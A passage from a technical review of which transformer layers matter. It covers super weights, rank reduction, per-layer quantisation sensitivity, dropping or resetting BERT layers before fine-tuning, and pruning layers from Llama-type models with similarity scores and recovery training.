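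An early layer may therefore be critical partly because of a single weight. This could explain an odd result from the Shapley study by Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, in which the feed-forward parts of the second layer in Llama 3 8B and the fourth in Llama 3 70B were among the most important. Super weights occur at the same depths in earlier Llama models, but neither paper tested the connection.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test. Removing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed greatly increased perplexity in all five models they tried. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, yet accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to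 its importance, and these tests don't establish whether every model has super weights.

They also found that nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples. These weights ranged from layer 1 to layer 12 of 16. Large spikes therefore arise well beyond the first few layers, though the model may still work without a weight that causes one.

These enormous values also complicate the noise correction that Shi and colleagues use. If a vector has 4,096 entries whose ordinary values have a standard deviation of 1, a single entry of 500 raises the standard deviation of the whole vector to about 7.9. Noise scaled to that figure is nearly eight times too strong for the ordinary entries. In a later layer where the ordinary values have a standard deviation of 10 and the large entry is still 500, the overall standard deviation is 12.7, so the noise is only 1.3 times too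 strong. Early layers would again receive the larger disturbance. The bias is small if the standard deviation is calculated separately for each token, since only a few tokens carry such values.

### Removing the weaker patterns from a weight matrix

A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount in another direction to the output. In symbols,

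W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where v is the direction a pattern measures, u is the direction it adds, and σ is its strength, with the strongest pattern first. The number of patterns is the matrix's rank. Rank reduction keeps the strongest few and drops the rest, which leaves the layer in place but makes its computation simpler.

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, reduced the rank of one matrix at a time, a method they called LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). They first tried it on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, with a test of simple facts such as a person's native language. Removing much of the rank of an attention matrix had little effect on the answers. In the feed-forward parts, reducing early matrices made the answers worse, but reducing matrices from around layer 20 onward improved them. The best single reduction kept 1% of the rank of a matrix in the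 last layer and raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% without retraining.

The improvement came mostly on facts that appear rarely in the training data. Before the change, GPT-J had often answered these questions with words such as "the" or "of". *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) attributes this to the late feed-forward parts, which raise the scores of words that commonly follow the current one, as "the" follows "in". These words can then outscore an answer that depends on the rest of the sentence. Such associations are still useful in ordinary text, and GPT-J's perplexity on its training collection rose slightly after a reduction, from 4.8 to 5.0.

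The best place to cut also varied with the model and the task. In Llama 2 7B, Sharma and colleagues got the best results between layers 24 and 30 of 32 on all eight tasks. In GPT-J, the best layer ranged from 7 to 27. In RoBERTa, which has 12 layers, the best layer was among the first four on five of the eight tasks, though accuracy did not improve on one of those five. This fits the other signs that early layers are less essential in BERT-type models.

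LASER does not disturb every layer by the same amount. In GPT-J, the late feed-forward matrices are more concentrated in a few singular components, so dropping the same share of the rank removes less from them than from the early ones. That could explain why reducing the rank of late layers does less harm, but not why it improves the model's answers.

### How many bits each layer needs

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. To save memory, engineers often round the weights to fewer bits, a process called quantisation. Four bits, for example, allow only 16 values. Rounding slightly changes nearly every weight in a layer. Mixed-precision methods give more bits to the layers that are most sensitive to this. *FAMPWQ* (2026) measures sensitivity by adding noise to the weights, and finds that it differs by orders of magnitude between layers of the same model.

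Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MXSens*, rounded the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the model's final output changed. Early layers were the most sensitive in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. *MXSens* attributes this to errors growing as they pass through later layers. In Qwen1.5 7B, the middle layers were the most sensitive.

These measurements do not correct for the size of the residual stream, so they cannot show that early layers would react more strongly to a disturbance of the same relative size. An engineer deciding which layers need more bits does not need the correction, because that decision depends on the total damage from rounding.

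In *ScaleBITS*, Li, Chou and colleagues (2026) rounded the whole model to 3 bits, restored one layer to 16 bits, and measured how much the loss improved. They argue that this is closer to practice than disturbing one layer of an intact model, since a layer's sensitivity depends on how precise the rest of the model is. In Gemma 2 9B, estimates based on the intact model ranked the layers incorrectly. The most sensitive layers in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B were near the beginning, the end or both, while Gemma 2 9B had a very different pattern. So the last layers sometimes need extra precision too, which is consistent with the damage that deleting the last layer can do.

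Sensitivity can also vary with depth differently in the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer. HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role*, estimated how strongly small errors in the weights of each part change that part's own output. In GPT-2 small, attention sensitivity peaked at layer 3 of 12 and varied 41-fold between layers, while feed-forward sensitivity rose about 4.5-fold with depth.

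| Model | What the researchers measured | Most sensitive layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | change in final output after rounding one layer | early | Harma and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | change in final output after rounding one layer | early | Harma and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | gain from restoring one layer of a rounded model | near one or both ends | Li, Chou and colleagues |
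| Mistral 7B | change in final output after rounding one layer | early | Harma and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5 7B | change in final output after rounding one layer | middle | Harma and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B | gain from restoring one layer of a rounded model | near one or both ends | Li, Chou and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | estimated error in the attention part's own output | block 3 of 12 | HosseinpourFardi and colleagues |
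| GPT-2 small | estimated error in the feed-forward part's own output | late | HosseinpourFardi and colleagues |

An estimate made only at a layer's own output leaves out what later layers do to the error, so the rise in the feed-forward parts does not show that late layers need more bits. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues tried a rough correction in GPT-2, multiplying each layer's score by the number of layers its error would pass through. With an average of 3 bits for the attention weights, this lowered perplexity from 86.4 to 43.9. Early errors therefore seem to do more harm than the local estimate suggests, but giving every layer 3 bits worked better still, with a perplexity of 38.4.

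Depth may also matter less than the type of matrix. When the same researchers rounded GPT-2's feed-forward matrices one at a time and measured the effect on the model's predictions, the best allocation of bits was often the same in every layer, with more for the first matrix than for the second. In Mistral 7B, a rule that assigned bits only by type of matrix reached a perplexity of 6.93 at an average of 4.5 bits, compared with 7.16 for their sensitivity estimate and 6.64 for the unrounded model. But that sensitivity estimate was local, and a rule based on the damage measured at the final output might have done better.

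## Removing or resetting BERT layers before fine-tuning

Researchers can also remove some layers of a pretrained model, or reset them to random weights, before fine-tuning it on a task. They then measure how much of the drop in performance remains after fine-tuning.

Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2021 and concerns BERT and related models, which have 12 or 24 layers and at most about 355 million parameters. Users fine-tuned these models anyway, so a loss in performance mattered in practice only if it remained after fine-tuning.

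### Dropping layers by position

Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, compared five ways of choosing which layers to drop. They used 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (which learns to predict tokens one at a time in varying orders). They dropped two, four or six layers from the late end, the early end or the middle, dropped every other layer starting near the output, or dropped the layers that changed their input least. They then fine-tuned each shortened model for three passes through the training data on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English tests.

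Dropping the early layers did the most harm in every model. When four or six layers were removed, dropping the last ones did the least harm. Without its last six layers, BERT lost 2.91 points on average and XLNet lost 1.81. The paper reports a loss of 0.89 for RoBERTa, but that figure fits an average over only five of the seven tasks. The published scores for all seven give a loss of 1.64. Removing six layers reduced BERT from 110 million to 66 million parameters and nearly doubled the speed of fine-tuning.

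The losses varied widely by task. The table shows the change in score, in points, after dropping the last six layers.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | −0.34 | −0.95 | −0.56 |
| Question paraphrase (QQP) | −0.72 | +0.43 | +0.07 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | −2.18 | −0.23 | −1.72 |
| Inference between sentences, small dataset (RTE) | −2.89 | −4.33 | 0.00 |
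| Inference between sentences, large dataset (MNLI) | −2.91 | −2.00 | −2.49 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | −3.49 | −1.73 | −2.32 |
| Sentence paraphrase (MRPC) | −7.84 | −2.70 | −5.64 |

Sajjad and colleagues attribute the large swings in scores on RTE and MRPC to their small test sets, which have only 277 and 408 examples. On RTE, BERT lost 5.05 points without its last two layers but nothing without its last four, and the 5.05-point loss was not statistically significant. On MRPC, BERT lost 7.84 points, making 81 errors instead of 49. That difference would pass the same significance test however the two sets of errors overlapped, though another fine-tuning run could give a different figure.

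The last layer was still somewhat useful after fine-tuning. When Sajjad and colleagues dropped only two layers, removing layers 9 and 11 did less harm than removing 11 and 12. The middle layers mattered more in XLNet than in BERT, which lost only 0.97 points without layers 6 and 7.

Dropping early layers, unlike dropping the last ones, also gives the remaining layers unfamiliar input, so fine-tuning has to correct that mismatch as well as replace what the missing layers did. Longer fine-tuning did not help, so a few more passes through the data cannot fix the mismatch. Retraining seems to matter, because Li, Yin and Liu found the opposite order when they removed layers from BERT-large without retraining it.

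### When similarity picks the wrong layers

The fifth rule compared the vector of one special token, which stands for the whole input, before and after each layer. If the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, Sajjad and colleagues dropped the layer. In BERT, a similarity threshold of 0.925 selected layers 3, 5, 8 and 9, and the shortened model did badly. In XLNet, a threshold of 0.9 selected layers 8 to 11, and the shortened model did well. The rule worked when it happened to select late layers. It may have failed in BERT because a layer can leave the special token's vector almost unchanged while altering those of all the other tokens.

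*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar failure in newer models. It compares three removal rules on four text-embedding models and one general language model, always keeping the first three and last three layers. The worst rule removed layers that barely changed which vectors were close together. Random removal was competitive when few layers were removed. When 20% of the removable layers were removed, the best rule reduced the average loss from 12.1% to 6.1%.

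### Resetting layers, and the amount of data

A shortened model might do worse simply because it is smaller. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) kept BERT-base the same size by giving layers new random weights instead of removing them. They kept the first few layers, reset all the later ones, and fine-tuned the whole model on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples. The tasks were SST-2, QNLI and CoLA. CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, has too few examples for the 50,000 setting.

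With more data, more of the benefit of pretraining came from the early layers. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a substitute for its pretrained middle and late layers from a large dataset, but still depends on those layers when the dataset is small. SST-2 with 500 examples did not fit the trend. The amount of data cannot be the only factor in Sajjad and colleagues' results either, since BERT's performance fell least on STS-B, which has only 5,749 training examples.

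Tamkin and colleagues also reset three neighbouring layers at a time, or kept three and reset the rest, using 5,000 examples. Early layers were generally the most useful, but the pattern depended on the task:

- On QNLI, almost all the benefit came from the first four layers.
- On SST-2, losing the middle layers was especially harmful.
- On CoLA, the benefit was spread more evenly through the stack.

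Resetting any single BERT layer before fine-tuning made little difference, except for the first layer on CoLA. GPT-type models fail without their first layer if they aren't retrained, so fine-tuning can evidently repair much of such damage, at least in BERT.

Shuffling all 12 layers before fine-tuning, by contrast, left BERT on average only slightly better than a model with random weights. The benefit of pretraining therefore depends on the order of the layers as well as on their individual weights. Llama 2 tolerated reordering much better in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but those moved only the middle layers, whereas Tamkin and colleagues' shuffling could also move the first and last.

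Probes were a poor guide to which layers to keep. A probe trained on any of BERT's first six layers scored close to chance on all three tasks, yet keeping those layers and resetting the others greatly improved the fine-tuned model. An early layer can thus be essential to learning a task even if a simple classifier can't use its output to solve that task. With only 500 fine-tuning examples, the results were closer to the probe results.

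### Resetting the last layers to improve a model

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, reset layers because fine-tuning the 24-layer BERT-large on a small dataset often failed, depending on the random seed. They reset the last one to six layers, along with a small component that feeds the classifier, and chose the number of layers that worked best on validation data. The table compares average scores over 20 seeds for the usual three passes through the data and for longer training.

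| Task (training examples) | Standard, three passes | Reset, three passes | Standard, longer | Reset, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (2,500) | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| MNLI (1,000) | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| CoLA (8,600) | 63.0 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 61.9 |

Resetting the late layers helped, so their pretrained weights were a worse starting point than random ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that these layers are "potentially overspecialized to the pre-training objective", which for BERT is mainly filling in hidden words. But the advantage of resetting on MNLI shrank from 14.2 points to 1.3 with longer training, so most of the benefit was faster learning.

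The effect also varied between models. RoBERTa-large improved from 78.2 to 83.5 on RTE, but its standard runs had a standard deviation of 12.1, so a few failed runs may explain much of the gain. On the same task, ELECTRA-large fell from 87.1 to 86.1 and BART-large from 84.1 to 83.5. ELECTRA learns to spot replaced words and BART to reconstruct damaged text, which may make their late layers better suited to new tasks, but the study did not test why the models differed.

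These results seem to conflict with Tamkin and colleagues' finding that small datasets leave a model more dependent on its later layers. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues reset at most a quarter of the layers in their main comparison, and found that the benefit levelled off or reversed as they reset more. Perhaps only the last few layers hinder fine-tuning, while those just before them are still useful when data is scarce.

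### Which layers fine-tuning changes

If late layers are specialised for pretraining, fine-tuning should change them most. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) tested this in BERT-base in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*. They calculated the similarity between the vectors of each pair of tokens in a sample of 5,000, in both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The correlation between the two sets of similarities shows how far a layer has kept its vectors in the same arrangement relative to one another.

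Fine-tuning mostly changed the late layers, but the extent of the change depended on the task. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a correlation of 0.84. After training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the model stayed close to the original up to layer 7. Training on dependency parsing, the task of identifying how words in a sentence relate grammatically, changed the model from layer 4 or 5 onward.

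A large change in a layer does not prove that the task required it. Merchant and colleagues point out that late layers could change most simply because the training signal starts at the output and may weaken on its way back. To test this, they froze the early layers, keeping their weights fixed during fine-tuning. MNLI accuracy did not fall much unless they froze the last two layers as well. SQuAD scores fell clearly when three or fewer layers could change, and freezing fewer layers was enough to lower parsing scores.

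They also removed the late layers and report that three layers were enough for comparable accuracy on MNLI and five on SQuAD. "Comparable" overstates the result, since BERT lost 2.91 points on MNLI in Sajjad and colleagues' experiments even with six layers left.

Even the late layers keep much of what they learned in pretraining. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports a similar comparison, with a correlation above 0.5 between late layers before and after fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues also found that probes could still recover most grammatical information from the fine-tuned models.

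The pattern extends beyond BERT. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning changed late layers more than early ones in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. It affected fewer layers in GPT-2 than in BERT, but changed the last ones more. Changes in T5's encoder, the stack of layers that processes its input, were larger than in BERT, although on some tasks the last layer changed less than the one before it. The pattern was weaker, however, in the two largest models that Abbes and colleagues tested.

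### Freezing the early layers

Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, measured how many layers need fine-tuning. They froze the embeddings and at least the first half of the layers in BERT and RoBERTa, then fine-tuned the rest. Training the last three to five of 12 layers, or the last six or seven of 24, reached at least 90% of the score from fine-tuning every layer on all tasks except CoLA. With only the last three layers of BERT-base trainable, MNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.0%, and the CoLA score fell more sharply, from 58.3 to 47.5.

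Freezing every layer and training only the added output layer reduced the models to 64% of their original quality on average. On SST-2, however, the large models did slightly better with 12 to 16 layers frozen than with none.

These freezing results show that the early layers' pretrained weights already suit many new tasks. They do not show that the early layers are dispensable, because a frozen layer stays in the model. Removing or resetting the early layers tests whether a model can do without those weights, and it usually cannot.

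Training fewer layers takes less computation. *AutoFreeze* (2021) saves computation by freezing early layers during fine-tuning as soon as they stop changing much. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) describes fine-tuning MPNet, a 12-layer relative of BERT, so that texts on similar subjects receive similar vectors. Training only the last two layers gave almost the same classification accuracy as training all 12.

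### LayerDrop: preparing a model to lose layers

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, changed the original training instead of repairing a model afterwards. Their method, LayerDrop, skips a random selection of layers at each training step, so that no layer can rely on all the others being there. If a user wants to keep r of a model's N layers, the matching rate of skipping is

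p = 1 − r/N

or 0.5 for a 12-layer model that will be cut to six. Fan and colleagues mostly used 0.2, which preserved the full model better, and recommended 0.5 for very small models.

They then removed every other layer. A six-layer RoBERTa made this way scored 82.9% on MNLI after fine-tuning, compared with 82.3% for a six-layer model trained from scratch. With three layers left, the results were mixed, and on MRPC the model trained from scratch did better.

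Sajjad and colleagues argue that LayerDrop is unnecessary for this purpose. In their tests, an ordinary RoBERTa without its last six layers scored 84.4% on MNLI, and it beat the LayerDrop model there and on QNLI, but not on SST-2. But that LayerDrop model was pretrained on less text. A version that Fan and colleagues pretrained on more data scored 84.1% on MNLI, only 0.3 points lower than the ordinary RoBERTa. The two groups also removed different layers. Sajjad and colleagues describe the LayerDrop model as missing its last six, whereas Fan and colleagues removed alternate ones.

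### Replaceable for a new task, useful for the old one

BERT-type models can lose their late layers before fine-tuning, perhaps because those layers are specialised for the pretraining task or because the new task needs less depth. Some results favour the second explanation. XLNet stayed within one point of its full score on QQP with only its first three layers. Classification accuracy also levelled off around layer 7 in RoBERTa and XLNet, although it kept rising until layer 11 in BERT. But only specialisation readily explains why resetting BERT's late layers can improve the model, and both explanations may apply.

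Despite these results, late layers may still contribute to the original task. Fan and colleagues removed random sets of eight layers from a 16-layer language model and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The layers nearest the input and output mattered most, and removing the whole second half was especially harmful. However, this experiment used a different task from the BERT ones, and the model received no further training to help it recover from the removal.

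Text-embedding models allow a closer comparison. They turn a text into one vector, so that a search engine can find related texts by comparing vectors. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) made embedding models from four GPT-type models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the last layers, including the final one, and trained the rest for 1,000 steps to give matching texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones.

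Mistral 7B lost less than 0.1 points on a set of 15 embedding tasks without 30% of its layers. Llama 3 8B scored about 65 with all its layers, 1.9 points less without half of them, and 59.7 without 80% of them. Removing 30% of the layers clearly lowered Qwen2 7B's score. By contrast, Gromov and colleagues' simple rule for shortening models that still had to predict text kept the final layer. That layer is therefore more important for predicting the next token than for representing a text.

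D K and colleagues also tested the output of each layer as an embedding before any training. Quality improved over the first 5 to 10 layers, worsened towards layer 15, improved until about layer 22 to 25, and worsened at the end. One would expect this final decline if the last layers turn a general representation into a prediction of the next token. But the researchers removed layers only from the end, so their results do not show how much worse removing early layers would be.

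Developers now make such cuts in working models. *GigaEmbeddings* (2025) reports that removing the last nine of a Russian embedding model's 36 layers lowered its score on a Russian benchmark from 69.3 to 69.1. Tateno (2026), in *Bekko Embedding*, cut mmBERT-small, a recent multilingual relative of BERT, from 22 layers to 13 and to four. The best selections kept an unbroken run of early layers plus one deep layer, usually layer 18 rather than the last. After training on about 1.1 billion pairs of texts, the 13-layer model scored 57.5 on a multilingual search benchmark and the four-layer model 56.2. After that much retraining, the results are better evidence of which layers make a good starting point than of where the original model kept its knowledge, and Tateno makes no claim about the latter.

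## Removing many layers from GPT-type models

People often use GPT-type models without fine-tuning them, so a developer who shortens one has to choose the layers more carefully than with BERT. In March 2024, two groups published similar methods. Gromov and colleagues removed a single block of consecutive layers, then repaired the model with a little training. Men and colleagues ranked the layers individually and removed the lowest-ranked, usually without repair. Both groups treated a layer as dispensable if the residual stream points in nearly the same direction before and after it, and both removed mostly late layers.

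### Choosing a block by angular distance

To remove n layers, Gromov and colleagues compare the residual stream as it enters layer l with the stream as it enters layer l + n, just beyond the block. They measure the angular distance between the two vectors, a and b:

d = (1/π) × arccos[ a · b / (|a| × |b|) ]

Here a · b is the dot product, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers use only the last token of each text, because in a GPT-type model only that token's vector depends on the whole text.

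The procedure has four steps:

1. Run sample texts through the intact model and record the residual stream at every depth.
2. Calculate the average distance across every possible block of n neighbouring layers. In a 32-layer model, for example, there are 23 blocks of ten layers.
3. Remove the block with the smallest distance and join the two ends.
4. If necessary, give the shortened model some recovery training.

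The first three steps take little compute because they don't require testing a shortened model. Blocks of later layers usually had the smallest distances, while blocks that included the final layer had the largest or nearly the largest. The method therefore mostly removes late layers but keeps the last one. In BERT, by contrast, Sajjad and colleagues' similarity rule had selected layers 3 and 5 as well as later ones.

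Recovery training lets the layers after the gap adjust to their changed input. Gromov and colleagues trained each model for 5,000 steps on 164 or 328 million tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. That is less than 0.02% of the roughly 2 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 2. To fit each experiment on a single graphics processor, they rounded the model's weights to 4 bits and froze them. They trained only small matrices added to the feed-forward parts, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

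### Accuracy stays level and then collapses

Gromov and colleagues tested seven models from 2023, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main test was MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. As they removed larger blocks of layers, accuracy hardly changed at first, then fell abruptly to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The table shows roughly where the drop occurred.

| Model | Number of layers | Share removed when accuracy collapsed |
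|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | 32 and 40 | 20% |

BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, gave similar results. Larger and deeper models generally tolerated bigger cuts. The researchers suggest that small models may have fewer spare parameters because developers train them more heavily for their size, or that a deep model can lose more layers before its performance drops. They link Qwen's low threshold to unusually similar blocks near its input.

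Recovery training improved MMLU accuracy only modestly and delayed its collapse until slightly more layers were removed, but it helped next-token prediction much more. Without recovery training, the loss on C4 jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same point as MMLU accuracy collapsed, whereas with it the loss stayed near its original level and rose slowly and steadily, even where MMLU accuracy collapsed. In Llama 2 70B, this continued until at least 80% of the layers were removed. A shortened model could therefore predict web text fairly well while doing no better than chance on MMLU.

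The paper does not explain why recovery training smooths the loss but not the accuracy. One possible reason is that the loss averages over every token, and many tokens are easy to predict from the few before them. MMLU accuracy depends on a single choice per question, and a small shift in the scores of the four options can change that choice.

Recovery training can also harm performance. In Mistral 7B, training larger added matrices improved the loss on C4 but lowered MMLU accuracy, perhaps because the model adapted too closely to C4. For three of the seven models, the researchers chose the matrix size by MMLU accuracy, so those models' MMLU results may be slightly too high.

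### Cutting from the second-last layer downwards

Since the best blocks to remove were nearly always late ones, Gromov and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no measurements. It keeps the final layer and removes the n layers just before it. For example, removing eight layers from a 32-layer model means removing layers 24 to 31, counting from 1.

Without recovery training, this simple rule did badly on Llama 2 70B. Accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ soon fell towards chance, and next-token loss rose quickly even after small cuts. With recovery training, the rule did almost as well as the similarity rule. It was slightly worse before the collapse, though the collapse may have come only after slightly more layers were removed.

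Gromov and colleagues conclude that recovery training repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the removed ones, instead of teaching the model new facts. This is plausible, because 328 million tokens of general web text could hardly teach a model 57 academic subjects. So a model whose performance collapses without recovery training may still have the knowledge, but its last layer may be unable to use the input it now receives.

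The paper directly compares early and late cuts only in Llama 2 7B, where removing early layers or random ones gave lower MMLU accuracy than removing the block with the smallest angular distance. The other models' results show that late layers are often dispensable, but they don't show how much worse an early cut of the same size would have been.

### Block Influence

Men and colleagues called their method ShortGPT. It gives each layer a Block Influence score, which is one minus the average cosine of the angle between the layer's input and output:

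BI = 1 − average of [ x(l) · x(l+1) / (|x(l)| × |x(l+1)|) ]

The average covers all tokens in a set of sample texts. ShortGPT calculates the scores once, on book text from PG19, and removes the layers with the lowest scores.

The same contribution from a layer scores much lower when the stream is long, as it usually is in late layers. Suppose the stream for one token is (1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), giving (1, 1). The dot product of input and output is 1 and their lengths are 1 and 1.414, so the cosine is 0.707 and the score is 0.293. If the stream for another token is (10, 0) and the layer again adds (0, 1), the output is (10, 1), the cosine is 0.995 and the score is 0.005. If the sample held just these two tokens, the layer's Block Influence would be the average of the two scores, 0.149.

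Block Influence and angular distance rank pairs of vectors identically, since both depend only on the cosine. But Block Influence covers all tokens instead of only the last one, and it scores each layer separately instead of scoring a block of layers together. Scoring layers separately can miss changes that accumulate. For example, if nine layers each turn the residual stream by 10 degrees in the same direction, each layer looks harmless, but together they turn it by 90 degrees.

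ShortGPT removed nine of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B, layers 21 to 29. That is 28.1% of the layers, so the paper's figure of 27.1% appears to be the share of parameters. The average score on 13 tests fell from 47.78 to 41.24, which is 86.31% of the original. The model kept 80.39% of its original average under a rival method that merges similar layers, and 72.79% and 68.73% under two methods that make layers narrower. Llama 2 13B kept 91.64% after ShortGPT removed ten of its 40 layers.

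These percentages overstate how much performance the models retain because they include points that a model would get by guessing. On CMNLI, a Chinese test with three possible answers, the intact Llama 2 7B scored 32.99%, which is no better than guessing, so it had no points above the guessing score to lose. On WSC, a test with two options, it scored exactly 50%, which is also the guessing score. The table shows how the retained share changes on four other tests when only points above the guessing score count.

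| Test | Intact | Shortened | Share of score kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.39 | 43.96 | 97% | 93% |
| BoolQ | 71.62 | 74.71 | 104% | 114% |
| HellaSwag | 71.26 | 53.02 | 74% | 61% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.91 | 66.43 | 85% | 59% |

MMLU, the test behind much of the evidence, was thus unusually insensitive to layer removal. In a version of Llama 2 7B with rounded weights, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78, while MMLU accuracy went from 43.17% to 43.35%. Men and colleagues also found that removing layers from the end backwards worked well on MMLU but gave relatively poor perplexity. The smaller models' scores for writing summaries fell almost to zero, which is early evidence that removing layers does more damage to written answers.

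Like Gromov and colleagues, they found a cut size at which MMLU accuracy dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to a few critical layers.

In a separate test, they replaced the missing layers with a small feed-forward network and trained the model on 50 billion tokens, far more than Gromov and colleagues used. The average score rose from 41.22 to 43.16, still well below the original 47.78 and less than a third of the lost points. Recovery training evidently does not restore every ability as well as it restores next-token prediction.

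### Why surviving a cut does not locate knowledge

Gromov and colleagues suggest two explanations for the flat MMLU scores. Current training methods may not make good use of late layers, or early layers may be especially important for storing knowledge. Removing a block of layers is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Late layers may hold facts that other layers also hold, so the model could still answer after losing one copy. Or they may hold details that a model needs to state an answer but not to recognise it among four options.

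The point at which a model collapses also does not show where its knowledge was stored. Suppose a model still answers well with 14 layers removed but fails with 15 removed. The fifteenth layer removed may contain nothing special, and the model may fail only because the other 14 are already missing. Testing that layer would require removing it alone from the intact model, and single deletions in the middle of the stack usually do little harm.

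Recovery training makes these results harder to interpret, as retraining did for the embedding models. A correct answer shows what the remaining layers can do after retraining, but not how the original model did the task.

### The silent and decisive phases

Shi and colleagues offer an explanation of the sudden collapse in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They follow a model's answer to a multiple-choice question from layer to layer, using the same margin as in their noise test. They call its average the decision margin:

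DM(l) = average over questions of [ score of the right option − highest score among the wrong options ]

If the four options score 2.0, 3.5, 1.0 and 0.5 and the first is right, the margin for that question is 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5. The researchers use the logit lens to get scores at intermediate layers, applying the model's final normalisation first.

The margin stayed negative through the early and middle layers instead of growing steadily, then became positive within a short stretch of layers and remained so. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this transition the silent phase and the layers after it the decisive phase. The transition came near layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3 4B.

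The silent phase has two parts. Up to about layer 13 of Llama 3 8B, the logit lens gives the same option for almost every question. From layer 13 to 18, the predictions spread over the options, and after layer 18 each option is predicted about as often as it is correct.

To see how pruning affects the transition, the researchers repeatedly removed the layer with the lowest Block Influence, recalculating the scores after each removal. If performance fell too quickly, they restarted from the best earlier version. This procedure removed layers from the decisive phase first, and accuracy held up. Once it began removing layers from the silent phase, accuracy collapsed and the margin stayed negative through to the output. They believe the shortened model has too few layers left to reach the transition.

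A model with a late transition should therefore tolerate only small cuts. Qwen3 4B has only about 17% of its layers after the transition, compared with just over 40% in the two Llama models, and it collapsed at much smaller cuts. Across all combinations of model and test, the depth of the transition correlated at −0.96 with the share of layers a model could lose.

The correlation rests on only three models. Two of them have transitions at almost the same depth, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between Qwen3 4B and the two Llamas. Those models also differ in size and training. A convincing test would need many more models with transitions at various depths.

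Part of the explanation is also circular, because the margin at the final layer is calculated from the same scores that decide the model's answer. A negative final margin in a collapsed model therefore shows that the model gives wrong answers, but doesn't explain why. The transition in the intact model is more informative because it helps predict how many layers that model can lose.

A comparison by Shi and colleagues gives the account some independent support. They removed half the layers of Llama 3 8B and compared each remaining layer with those of the intact model, using a measure of how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. On ARC-Challenge, a test of difficult school science questions, the average representation in the shortened model's last layer most resembled layer 24 of the intact model, but the representation at the position where the model must give its answer most resembled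 layer 9. The shortened model seems to have progressed further in processing the text than in reaching an answer.

They also removed one or two layers near the transition from an otherwise intact Llama 3 8B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Layers removed | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 82.76 | 64.40 | 80.30 | 74.83 |
| 17 | 72.27 | 56.98 | 80.58 | 68.74 |
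| 18 | 81.66 | 61.41 | 80.90 | 73.67 |
| 19 | 82.68 | 64.71 | 79.92 | 75.91 |
| 17 and 18 | 55.03 | 41.42 | 77.09 | 59.24 |
| 18 and 19 | 65.70 | 54.48 | 79.49 | 66.58 |

Removing layer 17 did much more harm than removing layer 19, as the account predicts. But removing layer 16, which is also in the silent phase, made little difference, and on PIQA, removing layer 17 did no more harm than removing layer 19. So the layers in the silent phase are not equally fragile, and layer 17 seems to matter for particular kinds of question. The silent phase's greater sensitivity to noise, described earlier, fits the general pattern but is not specific to layer 17.

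After Shi and colleagues removed 12 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, fine-tuning for three passes through the training data partly restored the transition. With 13 or 14 layers removed, fine-tuning improved the margin but did not make it positive.

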